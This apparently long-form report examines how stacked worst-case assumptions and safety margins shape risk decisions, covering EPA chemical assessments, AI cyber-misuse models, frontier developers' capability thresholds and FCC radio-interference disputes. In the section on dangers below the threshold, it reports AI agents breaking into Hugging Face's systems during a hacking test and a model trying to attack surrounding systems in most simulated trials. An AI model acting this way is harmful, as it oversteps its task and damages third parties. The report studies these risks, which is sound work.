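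Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to say how likely each estimate was, and regulators to act on the *expected value*, the average of the estimates weighted by their likelihoods. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is about 2 in 100,000. This is a fifth of the cautious estimate but nearly twice the most likely one. They argued that a society that especially fears cancer could give more weight to preventing it without inflating the estimate.

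Adam Finkel, of the research institute Resources for the Future, answered this criticism in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* (1989). He accepted that multiplying five values, each with a 5 per cent chance of being too low, gives a product with a much smaller chance of being too low. But a percentile measures how unlikely a value is, and many risks have a long tail of unlikely but enormous values. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about one home in five had more than that, because a few very high readings pulled the average up.

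In the radio example, the average interference is also above the median, by about 9 dB, so an engineer who set every term at its median would understate the average by a factor of eight. Finkel's point is therefore a good argument against treating typical values as a neutral choice, but a weaker defence of stacking, since the stacked estimate is still more than 200 times the average.

Finkel also argued that the EPA's calculations were incomplete, because assessors commonly ignored some kinds of exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower, and assumed that all people were equally susceptible. Caution elsewhere in the calculations might make up for these omissions. He pointed out that, for about two dozen substances with usable data from both humans and animals, one group had found that cautious extrapolation from animals matched the human results fairly well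 on average. That is useful evidence, though it covers few substances. He also cited an analysis of methylene chloride, a solvent whose estimated potency the EPA had cut by a factor of nine. According to that analysis, a true 95th-percentile estimate might have been 50% higher than the original figure.

Four years later, *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments* (Burmaster and Harris, 1993) made a narrower complaint about Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. The EPA had decided that no more than 5 to 10 per cent of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above its clean-up goal. Burmaster and Harris argued that the agency's guidance prescribed so many cautious values that clean-ups would protect people far more than the agency had intended. The public's wish for caution does not answer this argument, because the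 EPA had already decided what level of protection it wanted.

The complaint was common enough by then that *Conservatism & Uncertainty in Risk Assessment* (1992), from the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection, listed "compounding conservativeness" among the standard criticisms. Some of the disputed assumptions had no obvious percentile. For example, the EPA generally assumed that people might one day live on the contaminated land, according to *Risk Assessment Process and Issues* (1993), testimony from the GAO, the congressional audit office. That assumption is hard to place on a probability scale because it is partly a choice about which future uses to protect.

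Finkel agreed with Nichols and Zeckhauser that assessors should publish the full range of possible risks with their likelihoods, but they disagreed about how regulators should use it. Nichols and Zeckhauser favoured the expected value for most health risks, while Finkel would let regulators choose openly how cautious to be in each case. He thought that even a "best estimate" contains a judgement about whether it is worse to err high or low.

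Combining worst-case assumptions is still useful as a quick first check. At the conference that Ward-Bailey describes, the legal scholar Gary Marchant said that such combinations often grossly exaggerate risk but can show that an activity is safe enough to need no closer study. For AI misuse, the check is reliable only if it handles dependence correctly, as the neglected network shows.

### AI risk models that carry the uncertainty through

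Researchers have begun to build AI risk models that use a range for each input instead of a single cautious value. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyber attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each step of the attack, with the steps drawn from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics.

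To allow for dependence between steps, the team asked experts how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had succeeded and the attacker had an AI model able to solve a given benchmark task. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The team fitted a distribution to each answer and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew values at random many times to produce a distribution of annual losses. Each draw took all its values from the same expert, which kept one person's pessimism from cancelling another's optimism.

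Nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues also prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, to answer as five different experts. Using these simulated answers, they estimated that the AI systems of autumn 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The team had left out scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference, so this result doesn't describe cyber attacks in general. It also made the pessimistic assumption that attackers had full access to a model's dangerous abilities, and more simulation would not remove that assumption.

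In the ransomware scenario, the only one with both kinds of estimate, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated ones, in places by more than a factor of ten. The humans' distribution had such a long tail that its average lay above the middle half of the outcomes, much as in Finkel's radon sample. The simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges. The team thinks AI appeared to *reduce* the risk in two scenarios partly because the simulated experts had replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetrical one, which cut off the tail and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the disagreement in the ransomware scenario is enough to justify that advice.

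Anterola and colleagues use similar equations but give each input a single value. For one type of attack, they multiply the chances of success at each step and get about 0.084. Varying only two of the steps over plausible ranges gives results from about 0.05 to 0.12. They treat the figure as a placeholder because they ignore correlation between the steps and because they modelled the takeover of a network using step values from the ransomware scenario.

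Anterola and colleagues' headline estimate, which doesn't depend on that chain, is that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cyber attacks. This figure is proportional to their estimate of the current cost of cybercrime, $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. About 73 per cent of the added harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, against which they believe defensive AI works best. If defenders cancelled out all of that harm, $18.25 billion a year would remain.

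Evaluators can also combine optimistic assumptions as a check, just as Marchant would combine pessimistic ones. With the lowest cost of cybercrime and complete success in stopping common attacks, the estimated harm is still about $3.7 billion a year, above the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point. Their conclusion that harm from public access would exceed $1 billion therefore holds even if those two inputs are badly wrong. It could still fail if they have misjudged how many extra attacks AI would cause or how often those attacks would succeed, both of which they estimated themselves. They have not yet given each input a range and simulated the result, so nobody can say whether $67.9 billion is near the middle of the plausible outcomes or in the tail.

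## How assumptions become thresholds and safety margins

A developer can't act on a risk estimate until it has decided which test result will trigger which safeguard. It works backwards from a harm to a test score, then subtracts a safety margin to get the score at which it will act.

### From a harm to a test score

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, follow one example through these steps. An official has to decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help people attack critical infrastructure, and worries most about insiders, such as programmers at a power company who have no security training. These insiders already know how to write code and how their employer's systems work, so testing a model on those skills would reveal little about the danger it adds. But they lack the ability to move from machine to machine inside a network while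 running harmful code. Gekker and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10 per cent for how often the model writes code that spreads through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server.

Evaluators then need tasks that stand in for the real attack, and a score on those tasks that corresponds to the threshold. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold that is convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat model, and clear enough for experts to agree whether a model has crossed it. They want any argument about the threshold to happen during test design, before anyone has seen a result. Evaluators should also set some tasks below the threshold so they can see a model approaching it.

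The weakest step in setting a threshold is usually translating the dangerous capability into a test score. A score of 60 per cent on simulated networks might correspond to success in 10 per cent or 1 per cent of attacks on real power companies, and nobody can safely run the experiment to find out. If 60 per cent is the wrong threshold, subtracting a safety margin from it won't correct the error.

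### An invented trigger

Suppose experts have settled on 60 per cent as the dangerous score on a test of hacking tasks. (These figures are invented.) The evaluators believe an attacker with better tools could get 8 points more out of the model than they did. The developer won't test again for three months, and expects new tools and further training to add 5 points by then. Chance could also have lowered the score by up to 4 points.

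| Allowance | Points subtracted | Score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Score judged dangerous | – | 60% |
| Under-elicitation | 8 | 52% |
| Improvement before the next test | 5 | 47% |
| Measurement error | 4 | 43% |

The developer therefore acts at 43 per cent. A model that scores 45 per cent, for example, could reach 62 before the next test (45 + 8 + 5 + 4), so the developer can't rule out that it will pass 60.

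The evidence for each allowance varies widely. Further effort barely changed gpt-oss's hacking score, whereas better tools greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's. A developer that has already tested a helpful-only version of its model with the best tools it can build should allow less for under-elicitation than one that has used only simple prompts. Otherwise it counts the same pessimistic assumption twice, in the test and in the margin.

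The allowance for measurement error is the easiest to reduce. The 95 per cent confidence interval around a score near 50 per cent is about 10 points either way with 100 independent tasks, and about 4 points with 600.

### Which allowances to add together

Under-elicitation and later improvement both leave the model with more ability than the test recorded. These biases are in the same direction, so the developer should subtract both in full. Random errors can cancel, because a lucky choice of tasks may offset a harsh grader. Independent random errors therefore combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, like the independent inputs in the previous section. If the choice of tasks could shift the score by 4 points and inconsistent grading by 3, the combined allowance is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, instead of 7.

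Treating all three allowances in the table this way would be a mistake. The margin would shrink to √(8² + 5² + 4²), or about 10 points, and the trigger would rise to 50 per cent. A model that scored 49 would pass. If the two biases are as large as the developer believes, a capable attacker could already score 57 with that model and would score 62 by the next test, even with no random error in the measurement.

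The 8 and the 5 are also estimates, and each may include some caution. Suppose the developer expects under-elicitation of 5 points, give or take 3, and improvement of 3 points, give or take 2. The expected values add up to 8 points. If the uncertainties in these two estimates and the 4 points of measurement error are independent, they combine to √(3² + 2² + 4²), or about 5.4 points. The margin is then about 13 points and the trigger about 47 per cent.

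The estimates of missed ability and of improvement before the next test may well not be independent. A scaffold published next month could reveal ability that the evaluators missed and also account for most of the improvement before the next test. If both estimates could be too low for the same reason, simply adding them is closer to the truth. But if the developer has counted the same scaffold in both estimates, the margin is too wide.

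The downside of too wide a margin is easier to judge in months than in points. At 5 points every three months, 17 points is about ten months of progress. If the 8 points for under-elicitation turned out to be unnecessary, the developer would have introduced its safeguards about five months early. This conversion works only while progress is steady.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, makes a safety margin part of the decision to release a model. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's chapter, a developer has to define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer then decides whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin that takes account of uncertainty in three areas:

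- the sources of the risk, for example if the model gains abilities after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, including weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments;
- the safeguards, which someone may get round, switch off or subvert.

In the invented example, the 5 points for improvement belong to the first area and the other 12 to the second, with none for the third. That is reasonable while the developer justifies release by arguing that the model lacks the ability. Once the model has passed the trigger and the case depends on filters and refusals, the developer needs a margin on those safeguards, which can't be measured in points on a capability test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging how much margin that leaves requires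 knowing the lowest refusal rate that would be good enough, given the other safeguards around the model.

The code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size. One developer could subtract 2 points and another 20, and both could claim to comply. There is a good reason not to set a fixed number of points, which would mean different things on different tests, but this leaves the choice to the company, which gains from a small margin.

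Other parts of the code limit that freedom. Before release, the developer must describe its margins to the EU's AI Office, justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, and state the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The developer must also act if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, which works much like a further allowance for improvement. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose for themselves how much risk to accept, but must define their tiers in advance, so they can't relax them when a release is at stake. They can still revise the framework containing the tiers if they record how and why.

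The public may never learn how large a margin is, because developers need only publish summaries of their reports, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce a risk. CSET criticises this rule for limiting outside scrutiny.

### Buffers in the developers' own frameworks

Most large developers publish a framework that sets out their thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches them. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning evaluations" as the core of its risk assessment, and says it applies safeguards before a model reaches one of its Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added another set of levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas of risk.

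OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets different duties for two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The High level gives some warning of Critical, because a company that has already built safeguards for High can strengthen them, but nothing comparable gives warning of High.

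A developer also needs a larger margin if it tests less often. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored the 2025 frameworks of twelve developers. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance had increased sixfold, and Microsoft promised to repeat its tests at least every six months. Only Anthropic set its schedule by both elapsed time and growth in computing power. Seven of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on this point. In the invented example, testing every six months instead of every three would double the allowance for improvement to 10 points and lower the trigger to 38 per cent.

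Overall scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18. SaferAI's researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do. Some of the documents have since changed. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the EU code and a new Californian law.

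The review's findings on thresholds matter more for safety margins than its overall scores do. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10 per cent or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift that meant. No developer had set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. None had shown that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk within its own limits.

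Two companies put numbers on the harm they wanted to prevent. xAI specified more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI specified thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Neither stated what probability of such an event it would accept. Without that probability, nobody can use these figures to work out how capable a model would have to be before the risk became too high.

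SaferAI also found clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that let each company judge its safeguards against its competitors'. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another company had developed similarly dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic's safety margin could therefore shrink even if its own test results had not changed.

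### Acting because a capability can't be ruled out

Developers can also create a margin by changing what they need to prove. Under the ordinary rule, a developer adds safeguards when tests show that a model has reached a threshold. Under a precautionary rule, it adds them unless tests show that the model has not reached the threshold. In the invented example, a model that scores 45 per cent needs no added safeguards under the ordinary rule but does need them under the precautionary one.

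Taken literally, the precautionary rule would apply to almost every model, because a test can't establish an upper limit on ability. In practice, when a company says it cannot rule out a capability, it means the results were close enough to the threshold that its experts are no longer confident the model is below it. That distance is in effect a safety margin, though companies rarely put a number on it.

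It is hard to tell afterwards whether such a margin was too wide. The absence of an attack is poor evidence that it was, since the safeguards may have prevented one and severe attacks are rare anyway. Better evidence would come from later tests of the same model or, failing that, from how soon its successors clearly crossed the threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold that required them. The safeguards had to make it highly unlikely that attackers with realistic access and resources could consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic was willing to accept the burden of these safeguards before it had established that Opus 4 could provide such information, but its decision is little help in judging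 whether the margin was too wide.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. The company had expected to reach that level, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says it had set out its preparations the month before.

Whether OpenAI acted early depends on what High means. According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the threshold for helping novices create biological threats could refer to 0.01 per cent of them or to all of them. Those readings differ by a factor of 10,000, so two critics could agree about what the system can do and still disagree about whether the decision was premature or late. The same uncertainty affects decisions in the other direction, such as the release of gpt-oss, which relied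 partly on OpenAI's decision to place o3 below High.

In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Seven months later OpenAI placed a successor at Critical. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, but even if the margin in February was too wide, OpenAI would have needed the safeguards within months.

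### GPT-6 Astra's 25 days

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. ailabwatch thought the threshold sounded "extremely high".

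On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. It had a few days of test results and expert opinions. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

The precautions were a substantial burden. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. On 18 August many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Part of the burden came from security changes OpenAI was already making because, in July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test.

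On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developer. In expert-led assessments, it also escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On a hardened operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

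This case is the best evidence of the four that a precautionary margin was not too wide, because further testing of the same model supported the suspicion within weeks. But OpenAI made both judgements, using its own definition, and outside results are less clear. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports its tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

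That weakens the case for a classification that depends on attacking hardened systems. But the two companies may have used different targets, allowed different amounts of effort or meant different things by "hardened", and a failure in one set of tests doesn't cancel a success in another. Astra also took over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network. Overall, the evidence supports OpenAI's caution in August. It is less clear whether Astra fully met the definition in September, because two hardened products may not count as "many" and Zero Energy had no defenders.

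Even justified precautions can hinder people who mean no harm. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run, and warned that they would sometimes block legitimate work, including work by defenders. Gekker and colleagues argue that if overly strict tests repeatedly lead to restrictions that prove unnecessary, people may no longer trust the tests when a real danger appears.

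### Dangers below the threshold

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a wide margin below a capability threshold can fail to prevent harm, because the threshold doesn't measure what models are inclined to do. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, and nobody had asked the agents to attack the company. OpenAI later simulated the same kind of hacking test and gave models the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did.

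OpenAI concluded in August that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. By November it required one safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's standards.

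Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as reported in Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay. A company can set a waiting period without first agreeing on which evaluation score counts as dangerous, but the wait is useful only if the company learns or fixes something during it.

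OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that several companies could share, the technology site the-geek.ru reported in *OpenAI предложила ограничить мощность будущих нейросетей ради безопасности*. He would base it on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had better ways of monitoring what models do.

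Developers can measure perplexity during training, long before they could run a realistic hacking test, but it is a much less direct measure of potential harm than a hacking score. Once training reached a certain quality, OpenAI's models began to improve markedly in mathematics and cybersecurity, and the developers had not known beforehand which abilities would appear. If abilities can jump like this, a 5-point allowance for improvement before the next test may be far too small. A limit based on perplexity would need a margin wide enough to cover abilities that nobody has thought to test.

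## Comparing a worst-case model with a realistic one

The width of a safety margin doesn't show whether it guards against a real danger or one that almost never arises. One way to check is to build a second model from the conditions people expect in practice and compare it with the worst-case model to see which assumptions account for the difference. Radio regulators have made several such comparisons.

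### One router in two kinds of model

In the United States, narrow radio beams at frequencies around 6 gigahertz (GHz) carry signals between towers. These links serve emergency dispatchers, help control pipelines and power grids, and coordinate trains. In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed letting Wi-Fi routers share the band without licences. The companies and agencies with licences for the links feared that routers would make their signals unreadable.

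AT&T argued the licensees' case with a *fixed* calculation, which takes one transmitter and one receiver, gives each condition a single value, and returns a pass or a fail. AT&T chose six cases with a clear line of sight from a building to a tower and placed an imaginary router inside each building. It assumed that the router sent its full power towards the tower, on the tower's channel, all the time, and that only distance and the building's walls weakened the signal. It used a range of values only for the walls. According to the D.C. Circuit (2021), the federal appeals court that later reviewed the dispute, AT&T's study found that a router could interfere in all six cases.

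CableLabs, a nonprofit that supports broadband companies, used a Monte Carlo simulation instead. According to the court's opinion in *AT&T Services, Inc. v. FCC* (Tatel, 2021), it scattered about 800,000 simulated routers across New York City, near a microwave tower that they might interfere with. CableLabs used records from 500,000 working Wi-Fi access points to set the share of time each router spent transmitting. In 1,500 runs, no router caused harmful interference. A simulation like this shows how often each level of interference occurs, rather than giving a pass or a fail.

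Both results could be right, because AT&T calculated what happens if a badly placed router transmits on the tower's channel, while CableLabs estimated how often routers across a city would cause trouble. A typical Wi-Fi channel covers less than 7 per cent of the band, and the average router in CableLabs' data transmitted 0.4 per cent of the time. If those two conditions are independent, a given router transmits on a given frequency about 1/3,750 of the time. But if 1,000 routers were equally badly placed, at least one would be transmitting on that frequency about 23 per cent of the time. How often interference occurs therefore depends heavily on how many bad positions there are, which AT&T's six examples could not show.

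### Changing one assumption at a time

To compare two models fairly, an analyst first makes sure that both describe the same system and measure the same harm. The analyst then changes one assumption at a time and reports how much each change affects the result. Finally, someone checks the realistic model against field measurements.

In its decision to open the band, the FCC (2020) reworked AT&T's examples in enough detail for readers to work out the intermediate steps. The licensees' own protection criterion was an interference-to-noise ratio (I/N) of −6 dB. In one example, AT&T had calculated an I/N of 20.4 dB, or interference about 110 times as strong as the noise. The FCC got −15.0 dB for the same building and tower. The last column below, calculated from the FCC's figures, shows the I/N it would have got if it had kept AT&T's value for that assumption alone.

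| Assumption | AT&T | FCC | Reduction in interference | I/N with AT&T's value restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router's power | 1 watt | ¼ watt | 6.0 dB | −9.0 dB |
| Loss because the two antennas don't match | 0 dB | 5 dB | 5.0 dB | −10.0 dB |
| Loss from trees, buildings and other clutter | 0 dB | 18.4 dB | 18.4 dB | **+3.4 dB** |
| Loss over the distance | 119.0 dB | 120.1 dB | 1.2 dB | −13.8 dB |
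| Loss because the channels only partly overlap | 3 dB | 4.3 dB | 1.3 dB | −13.7 dB |
| Loss through the walls | 17 dB | 20.6 dB | 3.6 dB | −11.4 dB |

Together the changes come to 35.4 dB, a factor of about 3,500. Of this, 6 dB comes from the FCC setting a lower legal power limit than AT&T assumed. That limit is a safeguard, not a more realistic assumption, so an analyst should report its effect separately from corrections to the model.

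Clutter accounts for more than half of the difference, and it is the only assumption that changes the result by itself. With no clutter loss, the router fails the −6 dB test even with the FCC's values for everything else. AT&T said the clutter loss was close to zero because it had picked these sites for the towers' direct view of the buildings. The FCC answered, citing its own experience, that a signal travelling more than a kilometre nearly always meets something that weakens it. Measuring the signal along that path would have been better evidence than either argument.

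With the FCC's values, five of the six examples passed. The sixth failed at −1.1 dB, with interference nearly 80 per cent as strong as the noise. The FCC discounted that case because it regarded −6 dB as a cautious limit and because a router would seldom be transmitting on the tower's channel. It still used the fixed calculations to set the power limit. Doubling the power would have raised the sixth case to +1.9 dB and brought two others within 1.5 dB of failing, so the FCC kept the lower power limit.

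### What 1,500 clean runs show

The FCC called CableLabs' simulation the best evidence it had. Across 1,500 runs, CableLabs tested more than 1.2 billion simulated routers, but each run was a single snapshot of one tower. If the runs were independent, seeing no failures in 1,500 of them is compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 500, at 95 per cent confidence. For a link in constant use, that would be about 17 hours of failure a year. The evidence is stronger than that, because the simulated interference stayed far below the limit, but the extra confidence depends on whether the simulation got the rare, extreme cases right.

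The licensees criticized CableLabs for assuming that walls always weaken the signal by 10 to 30 dB, which left out the rare router whose signal escapes almost undiminished. The FCC admitted that the full range of losses would have been more appropriate, but thought using it would make no material difference. The licensees also doubted the 0.4 per cent figure for airtime. In the same data, 1 per cent of access points transmitted more than 7 per cent of the time, over 17 times the average, so a tower beside one of these access points would face much more interference than a typical tower.

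A model can use Monte Carlo simulation and still be unrealistic. The FCC rejected one submitted by a group of critical-infrastructure companies, which reached the opposite conclusion. The simulation assumed, among other things, that every person in the Houston area would be streaming ultra-high-definition video through their own access point at the same time.

### What the court decided

AT&T, electric utilities, broadcasters and a group representing emergency services sued. In December 2021 the court upheld nearly all of the FCC's decision without deciding whose model was right. Under American administrative law, the judges had to ask whether the FCC had considered the evidence and explained its decision. For a technical judgement, Tatel wrote, "a modicum of reasoned analysis" is enough unless there is highly persuasive evidence against it.

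The licensees argued that some router would eventually cause harmful interference somewhere among nearly 100,000 links. The D.C. Circuit answered that the FCC had never promised zero risk, had found the risk "insignificant", and could order an offending device to stop transmitting. It also accepted that the FCC did not have to obtain and publish the raw data behind every study. It agreed that the FCC seemed to have misdescribed a utility's study, but let the agency's rejection of the study stand because the FCC had given other sound reasons.

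The broadcasters won on one point, an objection based on experience in the field. They had told the FCC that when it opened another band to unlicensed devices, a similar requirement to listen before transmitting had failed to protect them and left the band partly unusable. The FCC had not replied, so the court ordered it to respond and left the rules in force meanwhile.

*Probabilistic Interference Assessments in Spectrum Policy*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, welcomes the ruling as approval for this kind of analysis. The FCC may now rely on a probabilistic study with much less legal risk. But the ruling is not evidence that CableLabs' estimate was accurate, since the court deferred to the FCC on the engineering. *Improving Spectrum Sharing Interference Criteria* (2022), an engineering survey, reports that the licensees were still worried after their defeat. The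 two sides also still disagreed about how much walls protect against the more powerful devices that the FCC had allowed in parts of the band.

### Four steps for assessing interference risk

A simulation can describe one hazard well and miss a larger one. Pierre de Vries, a physicist at the University of Colorado who served on an FCC advisory council, proposed a method called **risk-informed interference assessment** to reduce that danger. His paper for Silicon Flatirons divides it into four steps:

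1. List every significant way in which one service could interfere with the other.
2. Choose a measure of the consequences.
3. Estimate how likely each hazard is to cause consequences of each size.
4. Put the results together so that decision-makers can compare the hazards.

De Vries distinguishes three kinds of measure for the second step: radio quantities such as I/N, effects on the service such as lost pictures, and effects on the organisation such as lost revenue. Radio quantities are only proxies, and engineers often can't say how much extra interference will spoil a picture.

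The measure also needs a baseline, because services fail for other reasons. When the FCC considered a new service that might disrupt satellite television, rain already interrupted reception. The FCC limited the marginal risk by allowing the new service to increase those interruptions by no more than 10 per cent.

De Vries accepts worst-case analysis for services that can never tolerate an interruption, when protecting their frequencies is the only way to guarantee uninterrupted service. But he predicted in *Risk-informed interference assessment* (2015) that every established service would claim to belong in that group. Later that year, in *Testimony of J. Pierre de Vries* (2015), he told the US Senate that even for such services one should compare interference with other causes of failure, such as power cuts and operators' mistakes.

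### The weather satellites and the wrong hazard

The method's main test was a dispute over weather satellites. Satellites that pass over the poles send weather data to large dishes on the ground, and the signals are very weak when they arrive. The NTIA, the agency that manages the US government's own use of radio, recommended opening some of these frequencies to mobile broadband (NTIA 2010). The government then had to decide how far phones must stay from each dish.

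NTIA first assumed that every phone transmitted at maximum power. In 2013 an advisory committee used a realistic range of powers instead, which shrank the zones, but it kept other pessimistic values. OSGS (2020), a presentation on satellite ground stations, notes that the committee assumed the phone network was at full load 100 per cent of the time. Both studies considered only one hazard, phones transmitting on the satellites' own frequencies. The official worst case had the dish tilted just 5 degrees above the horizon.

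De Vries, Uri Livnat and Susan Tonkin went through all four steps in *A Risk-Informed Interference Assessment of MetSat/LTE Coexistence* (2017). LTE is the standard behind 4G phones. Besides the official hazard, they considered phones in the neighbouring band, which existing rules allowed right up to the dishes. These phones can leak some power into the satellites' frequencies, and a dish's receiver may fail to filter out strong signals on the phones' own frequencies.

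To assess the consequences, the team used two international limits on the interference reaching a dish. The first applies when the dish is at 5 degrees and allows interference above a certain power for up to 20 per cent of the time. The second applies at 13 degrees and allows interference above a slightly higher power for only 0.0125 per cent of the time, or about an hour a year.

The team then ran between 10,000 and a million simulations for each zone size. Each run placed phones at random outside the zone and added up the power reaching the dish. A 4 km radius met the first limit, but the second required 10 km. The official worst case therefore used the less demanding angle. At the higher angle, phones had to stay further away because the limit allowed so few exceptions.

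Phones in the neighbouring band were a much larger problem. Their interference exceeded the second limit by about 20 dB, a factor of 100, according to *Modeling Interference Risk* (de Vries, 2018). They caused about as much interference as phones on the satellites' own frequencies would if those came within 2 km. Widening the zone from 2 km to 10 km could therefore do little more than halve the total interference, leaving it about 100 times over the limit.

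The realistic model therefore supported smaller zones than the official ones, but it also showed a danger that no zone would remove. Officials had left that danger out, and their pessimistic assumptions about the hazard they did list gave no protection against it.

De Vries pointed out that nobody had complained of interference from the neighbouring band, which may mean that the model was itself too pessimistic. It could also mean that nobody recognised the interference. About 10 per cent of the images received at a station in Juneau, Alaska, were already defective in June 2015, before phones began to share the satellites' frequencies, and a station with that many failures may not notice a few more. Good records of those earlier failures would help to decide between the two explanations, but the team complained that they were unavailable.

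### How far to trust the realistic answer

The team also changed its assumptions one at a time. The table gives the radius needed to meet the second limit.

| Assumption changed | Radius of the zone |
|---|---|
| None | 10 km |
| Dish with higher gain and the limit that goes with it | 4 km |
| "Urban" surroundings instead of "suburban" | 5 km |
| Less variation in signal loss from place to place | 6 km |
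| More variation | 29 km |
| A different standard model of signal loss, suburban | 27 km |
| The same different model, flat open country | 67 km |

Some of these differences are real, since dishes and landscapes vary, but others come from the choice of model. Even the word "urban" is unreliable, because the model's categories derive from measurements made in Japan in 1963 and 1965. De Vries thinks today's American suburbs resemble the model's "urban" setting, which would halve the zone.

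Estimates of rare events are especially sensitive to wrong assumptions. If signals vary from place to place by 50 per cent more than the team assumed, interference with a 10 km zone is 15 dB over the limit, or about 30 times the limit. The same error matters less for a limit that allows exceptions 20 per cent of the time.

Under every change in the table, the second limit required the larger zone, and phones in the neighbouring band caused much more interference than those on the satellites' frequencies. The model is therefore better evidence about which hazard to tackle first than about how many kilometres to allow.

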